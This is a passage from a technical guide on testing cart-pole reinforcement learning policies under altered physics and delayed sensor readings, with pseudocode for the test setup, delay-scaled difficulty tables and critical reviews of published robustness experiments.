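The cart-mass error is the most misleading, because a policy supposedly tested on a cart of five times the mass would get a perfect score for balancing the original one. If the pole is heavier than about 1.47 kg and the total mass hasn't been updated, the effect of gravity reverses near the vertical and the pole rights itself.

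The cure is to recompute both products after every change, as MTEnv, a library with a variable-physics cart-pole, does:

```
set_physics(env, half_length, pole_mass, cart_mass, force):
    base = env.unwrapped
    base.length          = half_length
    base.masspole        = pole_mass
    base.masscart        = cart_mass
    base.force_mag       = force
    base.total_mass      = pole_mass + cart_mass
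    base.polemass_length = pole_mass * half_length
```

Borrowed code needs checking for other differences too. In appliedAI Institute's *Source code for training_classical_control.inverted_pendulum*, `length` is the full length of the pole, and the code halves it internally. The description of jeremybk21's copy mentions only the continuous action, but the failure angle is 720 degrees, and the version that runs many poles at once has a time step of 0.002 s. A quick check is to print every constant, then push a resting pole in one direction and confirm that it passes 12 degrees on the ninth step.

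Length and motor force are the most useful constants to vary. The pole's mass barely affects the growth rate, so a mass sweep needs a wide range to show anything. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues offer four ranges for a pole that is normally 1 m long, from 0.9–1.1 m up to 0.3–3.0 m. With Gymnasium's masses, the growth rate λ falls from 7.3 to 2.3 per second as the pole lengthens across the widest range. Settings should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so that half and double the normal value are equally far from it.

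A constant can stay fixed for an episode or drift within it. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues change theirs between episodes, either at random or in a cycle that imitates equipment wearing out and being replaced. The order of the changes matters if the agent is still learning, but it doesn't affect the scores of a frozen policy that starts each episode afresh. Chen and colleagues include two examples of drift within an episode: a motor that weakens steadily to 80 per cent over 1,000 steps, and one that cycles between 80 and 120 per cent. Motor force is the safe choice for drift in cart-pole because the equations of motion assume that the pole's length and mass are constant. Changing either during a fall leaves out terms that a real telescoping pole would have.

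### Delaying the reading

A first-in, first-out buffer is a queue. With a delay of five steps, the program adds the newest state to the back at every step. Once the queue holds more than five states, the program removes the one at the front and passes it to the policy. At step 5 the policy receives the starting state, and at step 6 it receives the state after the first push. The queue releases no state at steps 0 to 4, so the tester has to choose what the policy receives then, and in cart-pole that choice can decide the result.

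Gymnasium's *Observation Wrappers* page documents a ready-made delay that returns zeros until real readings arrive. In cart-pole, zeros are a valid reading, which means that the pole is motionless, exactly upright, and in the middle of the track. A deterministic policy always gives the same push for the same reading, so with a five-step delay it starts by pushing five times in one direction, whatever the pole is doing.

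Chen and colleagues return the reset observation instead, which is accurate at the start. With a five-step delay, the policy receives the starting state at steps 0 to 5 and pushes the same way six times. A pole that starts upright and at rest can recover from at most five such pushes, so the delay can make a policy fail before it receives any reading that reflects its own actions. A pole that starts with a lean can recover from more pushes if the first is in the correcting direction. The problem is smaller in Chen and colleagues' tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where the observation delay never exceeds 16 ms and the actions are continuous.

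An action buffer also needs commands to fill it at the start of an episode. Chen and colleagues execute the command from δ control steps earlier and repeat the first command until the buffer has filled. Gymnasium's cart-pole has no neutral command, so the buffer can only be filled with full-strength pushes, and alternating left and right comes closest to doing nothing.

Testers who care about a sensor that slows down in service can avoid the problem by starting each episode with fresh readings and switching the delay on after one second. By then the buffer holds real history:

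```
run_episode(policy, condition, start_seed):
    set_physics(env, condition)
    history = [ env.reset(seed = start_seed) ]
    for t = 0 to 549:
        n = 0 if t < 50, else condition.delay_steps
        action = policy( history[t - n] )
        state, fallen = env.step(action)
        if fallen: return "failed", t + 1
        append state to history
    return "passed", 550
```

The time limit must rise from 500 to 550 steps to make room for the 50-step warm-up, or no episode will pass. Falls during the warm-up come from the changed physics alone, so they should be counted separately. Someone testing a machine that has to start with a delayed sensor should leave out the warm-up and state what fills the sensor buffer at the start.

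The history must also start empty in every episode. Otherwise the policy's first readings come from the end of the previous episode. This is a particular risk in simulators that run thousands of copies at once and reset them at different times. lav2, a small project for the robot simulator Isaac Lab, handles it by setting the lag of a freshly reset copy to zero, so that its next reading is current.

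### Fractional, random and missing readings

A delay of 0.03 s is one and a half Gymnasium steps, so rounding it to one or two steps would change it by a third. Chen and colleagues timestamp each observation and interpolate linearly between the two nearest ones, so at 0.03 s the policy receives the average of the readings from one and two steps ago. This adds no error in Gymnasium, because the simulator changes every quantity linearly between steps. They still delay actions only by whole steps. Delaying actions by a fraction of a step requires a simulator that can change the force partway through a control step.

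For a random delay, the tester must decide how often to redraw it. Drawing once per episode keeps the delay constant within each episode. Drawing at every step produces jitter, and the policy can then receive an older reading than the one before. If the real system timestamps its readings and discards late ones, the test should do the same by never letting the index in `history` move backwards. Real delays tend to persist for a while. The example settings of lav2 reflect this, with a lag of up to three steps, a hold probability of 0.66 and an update period of three steps.

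Dulac-Arnold and colleagues add two sensor faults, each with an adjustable probability and duration. A stuck sensor repeats its last value, which acts as a delay that grows by one step at each time step until the sensor recovers. A dropped sensor sends a default value. If the default is zero, the cart-pole policy again receives a reading of a perfectly balanced pole, this time in the middle of a correction.

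A slow computer can also lengthen the control period, the time between one decision and the next. In Gymnasium, the time step `tau` sets both the control period and the step used to integrate the motion, so raising it also changes the simulated physics. Doubling `tau` from 0.02 to 0.04 s lowers the pole's simulated growth rate from 3.82 to 3.69 per second (the exact rate is 3.97), so the pole falls slightly more slowly in a test that is meant to be harder. It also stretches 500 steps from 10 to 20 seconds.

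It's better to leave `tau` alone and repeat each push for k steps, which is how Dulac-Arnold and colleagues model an agent that cannot process every observation. For periods that are not whole multiples of 0.02 s, the tester can cut `tau` to 0.002 s and hold each push for about ten substeps. Chen and colleagues vary the period this way, following earlier work by Peng and colleagues. They add a random extra time ξ to the normal period at every decision,

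Δtₜ = Δt₀ + ξₜ,

and hold the command for the nearest whole number of simulator substeps. The extra time follows an exponential distribution, so most additions are short and a few are long. In their test with a simulated arm that pushes an object, the mean addition is fixed within an episode and lies between 2.5 and 20 ms. Finer substeps slightly change the nominal physics, so the policy has to pass the unchanged task again before any of these results count.

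### Steps, seconds and λτ

Results should include the delay in seconds as well as in steps. The delay in seconds is not enough to compare poles that fall at different rates, but they can be compared using the unitless product λτ, where λ is the growth rate of the pole under test and τ is the delay.

With a delay of 0.1 s, λτ is 0.56 for a half-metre pole, 0.40 for the standard pole and 0.28 for a two-metre pole. Expressed as λτ, the limits from the linear theory are the same for all three. PD feedback fails at √2, or 1.41, and the rule that pushes against the growing part of the motion fails at ln 2, or 0.69. Under that second rule, the pole's swings already reach 12 degrees at a λτ of about 0.49.

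Two conditions with equal λτ can still differ in difficulty, because the track length (4.8 m), the control period (0.02 s) and the responses a frozen policy learned on the standard pole all stay the same. If a policy fails at a much lower λτ on long poles than on short ones, the delay alone does not explain the difference. Reporting the delay in steps, in seconds and as λτ lets a reader repeat the test, match it to hardware and compare it with other systems.

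### Taking ranges from hardware

The range of values to test should come from the real machine, if there is one. The relevant delay runs from when the sensor takes its measurement to when the motor's force changes, so it includes filtering, communication and computation as well as the policy's running time. A tester who times only the neural network will usually greatly underestimate this delay.

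The average is a poor guide to this delay. In *When Correct Outputs Aren't Enough*, Swami (2026) ran the same image-recognition model on the graphics processor and the main processor of a small Nvidia computer. When the machine was idle, the averages were close, at roughly 10.6 and 14.5 ms respectively. Swami then loaded the machine with other computation, memory use, wireless connections and disk traffic. The graphics processor still finished 99 per cent of its runs within 10.9 ms, but on the main processor the average rose to 104 ms and the 99th percentile to 165.1 ms. Swami says one slow run in a hundred is enough to break a control loop with a 100 ms deadline. According to the article's plot, about a quarter of the runs missed that deadline.

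These are one researcher's measurements of an image classifier on a single board, so the exact delays do not apply to a cart-pole controller, but they show that measuring on an idle machine can give a badly misleading range. For the standard pole, 14.5 ms is less than one step, while 165 ms is more than eight steps and gives a λτ of 0.66.

A policy that acts 50 times a second makes 500 decisions in a ten-second episode, and about five of them will be slower than the 99th percentile. The tester therefore needs to measure the far tail of the delay distribution, which takes many runs. Swami's 5,000 runs per setting leave 50 beyond the 99th percentile and five beyond the 99.9th. Slow runs also tend to cluster when another program is busy. Replaying a recorded sequence of delays keeps these clusters, whereas drawing each delay independently from the measured distribution would scatter the slow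 runs and make the test too easy.

A computer that takes 165 ms to process each reading, and handles one at a time, cannot produce a new action every 20 ms. The test then has to delay the readings and also repeat each action until the next one is ready. A system that processes several readings in parallel may have the delay but not need to repeat actions.

The range should extend below and above the measured values. For a robot policy that inserts a battery into a computer mouse, Chen and colleagues took an execution delay of 83 ms from hardware logs and made it the second mildest of four levels. On the standard cart-pole, 83 ms would be just over four steps, or a λτ of 0.33. The levels up to the measured value show whether the policy works in expected conditions, and the harsher ones show how much margin it has.

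Physical parameters also vary by different amounts in use. A motor may lose a fifth of its force as the battery drains, while a manufactured pole may vary in length by only a few millimetres. Testing pole lengths from 0.5 to 2 m therefore helps find the policy's limits but gives little indication of how often the machine will fail in use.

### Sweeps, then a grid

A one-factor sweep changes one quantity and holds the others at their normal values. It takes little compute and shows roughly where failures begin. Ten settings each of pole length, pole mass, motor force and delay make 40 conditions. Running five trained policies from 20 starts each per condition takes 4,000 episodes. Chen and colleagues use the same numbers of policies and starts in their main tests.

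Sweeps cannot show how two changes interact, so the next stage is a grid. The example below crosses five pole lengths with nine delays, concentrated where the theory suggests a two-push controller will start to fail. Each cell gives λτ. The table omits the zero-delay column, where λτ is 0, but the test should include it because it isolates the effect of length.

| Pole length (half-length in code) | 0.02 s | 0.04 s | 0.06 s | 0.08 s | 0.10 s | 0.12 s | 0.16 s | 0.20 s |
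|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m (0.25) | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| 0.7 m (0.35) | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 1.0 m (0.5) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 1.4 m (0.7) | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 2.0 m (1.0) | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

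Every row has values on both sides of 0.49, the value at which the simple rule's swings reach 12 degrees, so each length should have some manageable delays and some unmanageable ones. A real policy may fail at a lower value because each push lasts a whole step, which adds to the effective delay, and because the policy also has to keep the cart on the track.

The grid has 45 conditions. Running five policies from 100 starts in each condition takes 45 × 5 × 100 = 22,500 episodes. Running a reference controller once from each start in each condition adds 4,500, for a total of 27,000 episodes and at most 14.85 million simulation steps.

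The five policies should come from separate training runs that differ only in their random seed. A thousand episodes with one policy measure its performance very precisely, but another training run of the same algorithm may produce a policy that tolerates more or less delay. Testers should therefore report the results for each policy before averaging them.

All conditions should use the same 100 starting states. In Gymnasium, resetting with the same seed gives the same four starting numbers whatever the pole length. If the controller succeeds from start 37 with a delay of 0.08 s but fails with 0.10 s, the tester then knows that a harder start didn't cause the failure. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) tested several cart-pole controllers from a single arbitrary start, with 25 runs per condition. This keeps the comparison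 consistent but cannot show whether the ranking depends on the start. With a deterministic policy and a constant delay, repeated runs from one start would also be identical.

The reference controller has to run in the same code as the controller under test, with the same delayed readings and two pushes. A predictor given the changed pole length and the delay is a suitable reference.

### Fixing the pass mark

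The scoring rule can change the ranking of controllers. Glossop averaged the penalty for errors over the steps in each run. Under large step disturbances, Soft Actor-Critic scored slightly better than the other algorithms because it failed quickly, before accumulating many bad steps.

Average return can hide occasional failures. Gymnasium sets the reward threshold for the current version of the task at 500, while the older code at the University of Leoben sets it at 475. A policy that scores a perfect 500 in 95 of 100 episodes and falls immediately in the other five would average just over 475, which passes the older threshold.

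A simple rule for the example grid is that an episode passes if the pole and cart stay within their limits for ten seconds after the delay begins, and a policy passes a condition if at least 95 of its 100 episodes pass. A policy that fails this rule in the nominal environment should not be tested on the grid. The time of each failure and the limit that ended the episode are also worth recording, because the pass rate doesn't distinguish a pole that topples in half a second from a cart that drifts off the track after nine seconds.

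The tester should write these rules down before running the grid, because anyone who adjusts the disturbance range or the pass mark after seeing the scores can make almost any policy look robust. Glossop tuned the disturbance ranges by hand until the controllers failed, which is a sensible way to find the region worth testing. The tester can do this tuning in the initial sweeps if those sweeps use different starting seeds from the grid, and preferably different trained policies as well.

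## Experiments that change the physics

According to linear theory, if sensor readings arrive without delay, a single set of high enough proportional-derivative gains can balance a cart-pole whether the pole is short or long, light or heavy, and whether the motor is strong or weak. Trained policies nevertheless fail under such changes. Published experiments differ on how badly, partly because the researchers trained, tuned and scored their policies differently.

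### Weaker motors and different poles

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, trained several agents on the standard Gymnasium task for 500 episodes, then tested the frozen policies under changed conditions. Their method, RFL-TV, plans for the worst case, as in a robust Markov decision process. Its objective lets the probabilities of the next states shift against the agent by an amount σ. The three baselines, which allow no such shift, were DQN (deep Q-network), a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action; GOLF, which uses optimistic estimates to guide exploration; and GOLF-DUAL, which adds the same extra network as RFL-TV but sets σ to zero. Each reported score averages 20 episodes from each of three training runs.

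RFL-TV's gains were largest against DQN. When the motor lost 40 to 80 per cent of its force, RFL-TV scored roughly 150 to 400 out of 500, DQN stayed below about 260, and the GOLF methods mostly scored between 60 and 380. At losses of 40 to 50 per cent, RFL-TV typically beat the GOLF methods by only 5 to 15 per cent, which is a small gap given three training runs. On poles from a quarter to twice the standard length, RFL-TV stayed near 500, while the best baseline ranged from about 330 to 480.

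The weak-motor scores appear to be well below what the task allows. With a fifth of its force, the motor still pushes at 2 N, which balances gravity at a lean of 0.186 radians, or 10.6 degrees. In the linear model of the pole's angle, a controller can recover whenever θ + θ̇/λ is smaller than that lean, and no Gymnasium start exceeds 0.063 radians. Even 1 N would be enough, although this calculation ignores the ends of the track. At zero force, no policy can affect the pole, which usually falls within a few dozen steps, so that setting is useful only for checking that all methods score the same.

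In a third test, the environment replaced some of the agent's pushes with random ones. Half of these random pushes match the agent's choice, so replacing 30 per cent makes about 15 per cent of all pushes wrong. The average force in the intended direction also falls to 70 per cent of its normal value, which makes the test similar to a weaker motor with added noise. With 20 to 50 per cent of pushes replaced, RFL-TV scored about 15 to 30 per cent higher than the best baseline.

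The pole-length comparison is hard to interpret because the baselines had apparently not mastered the nominal task. The best baseline never scored above about 480, even at the standard length, so some of the gap may exist without any change in physics. A fairer comparison would train every agent until it passed the nominal test and only then change the pole.

Tuning also favoured the robust method. Ghosh and colleagues chose one of its settings, a slack parameter β, separately for each kind of change, picking whichever value performed best. An engineer who doesn't know whether the motor will weaken or the actions will become noisy can't do this. Widening the extra network's two layers from 64 to 256 units also raised the return by roughly 100 to 250 per cent at one representative change in pole length.

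It is also unclear that worst-case planning produced the gain. If v is the ordinary estimate of the next state's value and g is the output of the extra network, the printed algorithm adds this correction to v:

max(g − v, 0) − (1 − σ)g.

The correction is supposed to lower the estimate to its worst case. But the training step for g penalises the size of the correction wherever it exceeds β, and setting g to zero removes the correction completely, leaving an ordinary learning target that uses the smaller of two value estimates. If the experiments ran the algorithm as printed, some of the improvement may come from that pair of estimates or from tuning. Returns rose with σ, so the robust setting had some effect, though perhaps not the intended one.

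A comparison with OPROVI-TV, which solves the worst-case equations exactly for a table of states, raises a similar doubt. With σ at 0.6, RFL-TV typically scored 150 to 300 per cent higher than OPROVI-TV at most pole lengths. Since no method can beat an exact solution on the problem it solves, either dividing the continuous state into table cells lost too much detail, or scores on longer and shorter poles are a poor measure of how well the methods handle the worst case they were designed for.

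### Lower mass and a safety filter

A second controller can also intervene when a policy is close to failure. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained a cart-pole policy to choose both a force and how long to hold it. This approach, called *self-triggered control*, reduces the number of sensor readings and commands the system needs. The policy chose from 41 forces of up to 20 N and eight holding times from 0.04 to 0.32 s. The finer choice of force is essential because a full-strength push held for 0.32 s would topple the pole.

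A safety filter checked every choice. It used a simple model to predict the pole's lean at the end of the hold. If the predicted lean exceeded 12 degrees, or the cart had moved 1.92 m from the centre, the filter replaced the chosen force with one from a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a linear controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and effort. The filter held that force for only 0.04 s before the next decision.

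The classical self-triggered controller used the same LQR but had no filter. At each decision it chose the longest hold for which its model predicted that the system would approach balance fast enough. Haroon and colleagues then scaled the mass in the simulator without telling either controller, and ran 100 episodes of up to 50 s at each setting:

| Controller | 0.7 × mass | Nominal mass | 1.3 × mass |
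|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, nominal training | 0.201 s; filter 13.91% | 0.317 s; filter 0% | 0.309 s; filter 0.81% |
| Learned, domain randomization | 0.296 s; filter 0.16% | 0.319 s; filter 0.02% | 0.315 s; filter 0.29% |
| Classical, no filter | Failed | 0.212 s | 0.266 s |

The times are average hold times, and the percentages are the share of decisions in which the filter intervened. The learned policies come from a single training seed.

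Reducing the mass makes every push stronger. Scaling the masses of both the cart and the pole to 0.7 of their original values increases the effect of each newton on the pole by 43 per cent and leaves the growth rate λ unchanged. Scaling only the cart's mass increases the effect by 41 per cent and barely changes λ. Scaling only the pole's mass changes both quantities by about 1 per cent, which could hardly make a working controller fail. The classical controller therefore probably failed by overcorrecting, because it held pushes that had about 40 per cent more effect than in its model.

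Another test supports this explanation. An LQR that held every force for 0.317 s failed at nominal mass but lasted the full 50 s at 1.3 times the mass, where each push had less effect. Making the cart lighter has a similar effect to making the motor stronger, so a tester who only weakens the motor would miss this kind of failure.

The filter helped the learned controller survive. At 0.7 times the mass, it overrode about one in seven of the policy's decisions. Its holds are short, so they took up only about 3 per cent of the running time, but they came when the policy's choice looked dangerous. The filter stayed on throughout the mass tests, so they cannot show whether the policy would have survived alone. They also compare a policy that has a backup with a classical controller that has none. Giving the classical controller the same filter would show how much the learning contributed.

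The filter affected training as well. When Haroon and colleagues trained and tested without it at nominal mass, the average hold across three seeds fell from 0.308 to 0.167 s. The pole and cart also moved more under the learned policy than under the classical controller. Over a nominal episode, the pole's root-mean-square lean was about 2.6 degrees instead of 0.1 degrees, and the cart's root-mean-square distance from the centre was about 23 cm instead of 1 cm.

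Domain randomization removed most of the need for the filter. Haroon and colleagues drew a new mass between 0.6 and 1.4 times nominal for each training episode. The policy then needed the filter on only 0.16 per cent of decisions at 0.7 times the mass, with almost no loss at nominal mass, but both test masses lay inside the training range. The same training was less useful on a simple pendulum at 1.3 times the mass, where filter use rose slightly, from 4.99 to 6.42 per cent.

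A constant sideways force on the cart was harder to handle. At 2 N, the same bias that Selfridge and colleagues gave their motor in 1985, the filter intervened on 10.11 per cent of decisions. The standard deviation across episodes was 17.22 percentage points, so the rate varied widely between episodes. The policy tested was probably the one trained with domain randomization, because its results without the extra force match that policy's nominal results exactly. If so, training on varied masses gave only limited protection against a constant force.

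Under a 1 N force, Haroon and colleagues report a smaller cart position error for the classical controller (2.951) than for the learned policy (3.345), yet they also credit the learned policy with better control of the cart's position. The learned policy did hold its commands more than twice as long as the classical controller.

### Earlier tests of pole length

The earlier work was mainly concerned that planning for the worst case made policies too cautious. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019) trained agents on cart-pole with a pole length of 0.75 and tested them over 200 episodes at other lengths. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps. One agent, robust DQN, valued each action by its worst outcome across 15 pole lengths drawn from a normal distribution around 0.75. Another, DQN-URBE, added a bonus for actions whose robust value was uncertain,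 to encourage exploration.

Robust DQN handled changed pole lengths but scored poorly at the length it had trained on. DQN-URBE scored best at that length and on longer poles. DQN-UBE, which explored much like DQN-URBE but didn't plan for the worst case, was the most sensitive to changes in length. Exploration alone therefore did not provide the robustness, and worst-case planning alone lowered the score at the training length.

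In a separate experiment, Derman and colleagues let two agents, DQN-URBE and robust DQN, converge, then changed the pole length from 0.75 to 1.25 and continued training. DQN-URBE had learned more slowly at first, but it returned to the maximum score, while robust DQN never regained its earlier level. Lengthening the pole lowers the growth rate λ by 23 per cent, whether the stated length is the full pole or half of it, so the pole falls more slowly. The cart has to travel further to catch it, but the longer pole was manageable, since DQN-URBE recovered. Robust DQN probably failed to recover because it explored too little. In 200 test episodes at the original length, it visited a much narrower range of cart positions and pole angles than DQN-URBE did.

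Unlike the 200-episode tests, this experiment measures relearning, so it does not show which agent would keep the pole up when its length first changes.

In 2020, the real-world RL suite of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues made changed physics part of a standard set of tests. The suite adds changed physical constants, delays, noise and sensor faults to tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, singly or in combination. For cart-pole, a tester can vary the pole's length, its mass and the friction in its joint. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues report that policies trained without such changes often failed completely when the constants changed.

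Their result looks worse than the near-perfect pole-length scores of Ghosh and colleagues, but the tasks differ. The suite uses the swing-up version, where the policy must time its pushes to the pole's natural period, which grows with the square root of the pole's length. A policy that mistimes them may never get the pole upright, even if it could balance it from there. A low swing-up score alone therefore doesn't show whether the policy failed at swinging the pole up or at balancing it.

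### The collapse at 1.25 kg

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint*, Hou, Pang and colleagues (2020) trained a standard actor-critic policy, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value, and a robust version. The robust training replaces each observed next state with a worse one, and a distance penalty keeps the replacement close to the observed state. Hou and colleagues then ran each policy 100 times at each of several motor forces and pole masses.

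When Hou and colleagues raised the force from 10 N to around 100 N, the robust policy kept the pole up for longer than the standard one. They also raised the pole's mass, and both policies suddenly did much worse above 1.25 kg. The researchers interpret this as a sudden change in the environment's dynamics and conclude that pole mass is probably a poor choice for testing robustness.

The equations of motion contain no such sudden change. As the pole's mass rises from 0.1 to 1.25 kg, the growth rate λ rises smoothly from about 4.0 to 5.0 per second, and the effect of each newton on the pole falls by 22 per cent. A full push can still balance gravity at a lean of 26 degrees, more than twice the failure angle. Without sensor delay, a heavier pole should be somewhat harder to control but still well within the motor's ability.

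A gradual change in physics can cause a sudden failure, because a controller may lose stability at a particular threshold. The smallest workable proportional gain, gM, rises with the pole's mass, so a controller set to 22 newtons per radian could balance a 1.2 kg pole but would drop a 1.3 kg one. The two trained policies may have had similar thresholds, but this explanation is less convincing because they were trained separately and would have to reach those thresholds at nearly the same mass.

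An error in the simulation would explain the shared threshold better. If a tester changes only the pole's mass, the simulator can go on using the old total of 1.1 kg, as described earlier. The error is small at first but grows rapidly near 1.25 kg:

| Pole mass | λ, correct total mass | λ, old total mass | Effect of each newton, correct | Effect of each newton, old total mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
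| 0.1 kg | 4.0 per s | 4.0 per s | 1.5 rad/s² | 1.5 rad/s² |
| 0.5 kg | 4.4 per s | 4.7 per s | 1.3 rad/s² | 2.1 rad/s² |
| 1.0 kg | 4.8 per s | 6.8 per s | 1.2 rad/s² | 4.3 rad/s² |
| 1.25 kg | 5.0 per s | 10.0 per s | 1.1 rad/s² | 9.2 rad/s² |
| 1.4 kg | 5.1 per s | 18.0 per s | 1.1 rad/s² | 30.0 rad/s² |

If the total mass is wrong, pushing a resting 1.25 kg pole in one direction tips it past 12 degrees on the fourth step instead of the tenth. At 1.4 kg, a single push makes the pole lean about 7 degrees by the next step. Any policy trained on the standard pole would probably fail under these conditions, even if its training was robust.

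This explanation remains a hypothesis. Hou and colleagues used an older version of the environment and do not describe how they set the mass. Running the same policies with and without recomputing the total mass would test it. If the drop near 1.25 kg disappears when the total is correct, the simulator caused it. Otherwise, the policies have a real weakness. Until then, the result is weak evidence about how the policies handle heavy poles.

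The force results avoid this problem because the simulator uses a new force correctly, but they still come from one trained policy of each kind. The robust method also had some help from Hou and colleagues, who used their knowledge of cart-pole's dynamics to choose the starting direction for its state changes.

### What robust training gained and what it cost

The cart-pole studies measured different things, so their gains cannot go on a single scale. What each study reports for the changed and the nominal task is as follows:

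| Training method | Result under changed physics | Cost in the nominal environment |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case next-state probabilities, Ghosh and colleagues | Near 500 across pole lengths; best baseline 330–480 | None visible |
| Worst nearby next state, Hou and colleagues | Longer survival at very high force; no protection above 1.25 kg | None visible |
| Worst of 15 pole lengths, Derman and colleagues | Less sensitive to length than DQN-UBE | Lower score |
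| Worst of 15 lengths plus exploration bonus, Derman and colleagues | Best score on longer poles | No loss of score, but slower learning |
| Domain randomization over mass, Haroon and colleagues | Filter use at 0.7 × mass fell from 13.91% to 0.16% | Almost none |

Robustness did not always reduce nominal performance, but a score capped at 500 can hide a reduction. Two policies may both reach the cap even if one lets the pole sway far more. Ghosh and colleagues also chose σ for its nominal performance, which makes a visible loss less likely.

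Domain randomization has the best-supported gain for the resources it requires, although the evidence comes from one training seed and from masses inside the training range. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) call testing inside the training range interpolation and testing outside it extrapolation. Success at 0.7 times the nominal mass is weak evidence of success at 0.4 times. To measure extrapolation, a tester would have to use values beyond the training range.

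Packer and colleagues also compared ordinary algorithms with methods designed to generalise, on tasks that included cart-pole. One of these methods concentrated training on the environments where the policy did worst, and another used a network with memory that could adapt during a run. Overall, the ordinary algorithms generalised better. Glossop later compared algorithms in safe-control-gym, an open-source set of control tasks, and found that those designed for robustness performed about as well as the others. A new robust method therefore needs a well-trained ordinary policy as its baseline, preferably one trained on the same range of physics.

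A context-aware policy receives the changed constant, such as the pole's length, as an additional input, or estimates it from recent motion. Haroon and colleagues withheld the mass from their policy to test a controller that lacks this information. Supplying the mass in deployment would require estimating it while the system runs, and a wrong estimate could itself cause harm.

In cart-pole without sensor delay, this information may not help much, since one set of high gains can handle a wide range of poles and motors. With a delay of 0.2 s, the gains have to match the motor's strength much more closely, and a controller given this strength could choose the right ones. Context-aware policies should therefore help most when the physics changes and the readings are also late, a combination that none of these cart-pole experiments tested.

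## Experiments that delay the sensor

Most published delay experiments train the agent with the delay, so they don't show what happens when the sensor slows down after training. Few published experiments test a frozen policy with late readings on cart-pole or similar pendulums. The clearest is a small demonstration by a single developer, who tested only one length of delay.

### Frozen policies given late readings

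The developer's tool, deltatau-audit, runs a policy under altered timing and reports how much of its normal score it keeps. deltatau-audit's *CartPole Baseline GRU (Before Fix)* covers a cart-pole policy built on a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network with a memory that it updates at every step. deltatau-audit's *CartPole Speed-Randomized GRU (After Fix)* covers a policy retrained at randomly varied speeds. "Speed" apparently means the number of simulator steps per decision, so at speed 5 the policy would hold each push for 0.1 s instead of 0.02 s. The tool ran 30 episodes per condition:

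| Condition | Delay or hold on the standard cart-pole | λτ | Original policy | Retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation delay of one step | 0.02 s | 0.08 | 82% (72–94) | 95% (89–102) |
| Speed jitter, 2 ± 1 | 0.02–0.06 s | 0.08–0.24 | 66% (52–83) | 115% (103–129) |
| Speed 1, then 5, then 1 again | 0.02 s, then 0.1 s | 0.08, then 0.40 | 23% (18–30) | 62% (46–79) |
| Speed 5 throughout | 0.1 s | 0.40 | 12% (9–16) | 49% (33–67) |

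The percentages are relative to each policy's score at normal timing, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. For the speed changes, τ is how long the policy holds each push, not a delay. A policy that holds a push for 0.1 s starts from a fresh reading, which becomes out of date during the hold.

The original policy lost 18 per cent of its score with a delay of one step. The weakness almost certainly lies in the policy rather than the task, because a delay this short should be harmless. Its λτ of 0.08 is about a sixth of the value at which the simple two-push rule's swings reach 12 degrees. The result at speed 5 is less clear, because a single push of 0.1 s sets a resting pole turning so fast that fine corrections are impossible. Testing a reference controller with the same holds would show how much of that loss was avoidable.

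The retrained policy's 115 per cent under jitter shows why these percentages can mislead, since each is relative to the policy's own score at normal timing. If the usual cap of 500 applied, the retrained policy scored at most 435 at normal timing, so it had not mastered the unchanged task. The tool might also count rewards differently when the speed varies, which would be another reason not to compare the percentages. If the original policy had a perfect score at normal timing, its 82 per cent with a late sensor would be 410 points and the retrained policy's 95 per cent would be at most 413, an improvement of no more than three points.

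The evidence for a gain after the mid-episode speed change is stronger. Under the same assumption, the original policy scored 115 points, and the retrained policy would have done worse only if its nominal score was below 185. However, each report covers a single policy, so the confidence intervals measure variation between episodes, not between training runs.

### Early experiments with the delay in training

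In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) included delay in an early shared set of tests for deep reinforcement learning. In their cart-pole, an action took effect three frames, or 0.15 s, after the agent chose it. With the standard pole, λτ would be 0.60, well below the limit of 1.41 for proportional-derivative (PD) feedback. They also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the readings. For the pole's angle, that is 0.1 radians, half the tilt at which an episode ended, so the task tested robustness to noise at least as much as robustness to delay.

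The agents used recurrent networks that received past observations and past actions. An agent could earn up to 10 points per step for up to 100 steps, for a maximum score of 1,000. The best algorithm, truncated natural policy gradient, averaged 916. The closely related TRPO (trust region policy optimization) averaged 606, and a random policy scored 101. TRPO had scored 960 when the agent received no velocities and 980 when the pole's length varied by up to half. Noise and delay together therefore lowered its score far more than either change.

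These scores average over all of training, so a slow learner can score badly even if its final policy balances the pole perfectly. The unmodified task isn't a clean baseline either, because it had 500-step episodes and used networks without memory. On the swing-up version, listed in the results as "Inverted Pendulum", the best agent scored only about 12 out of 100 with noise and delay. But the best scores were about 5 without velocities and about 15 with varying pole lengths, so delay can't be the main reason for the low score.

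Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested delay separately from noise, varying it from 0 to 20 steps. In their cart-pole swing-up, 20 steps last 0.2 s, which gives a λτ of about 0.79 when the pole is near the top. They trained two algorithms for 30,000 episodes with five random seeds, and averaged the last 100 episodes. Scores fell as the delay grew, and observation delay lowered them about as much as action delay did.

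At a λτ of 0.79, a PD controller acting on old readings can still balance the pole if its gains are right, so the task may still have been possible when the scores fell. A late reading also breaks the Markov property that both algorithms rely on, and in a swing-up the agent has to time its pushes to a pole that has moved since the reading.

Delaying rewards did much less harm. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues delayed them by up to 100 steps, or 1 s in cart-pole, and saw a significant drop in performance only towards the end of that range. An agent with delayed rewards still sees where the pole is now, but during training it has more trouble working out which action earned the reward. A frozen policy doesn't use rewards, so delaying them would not affect it.

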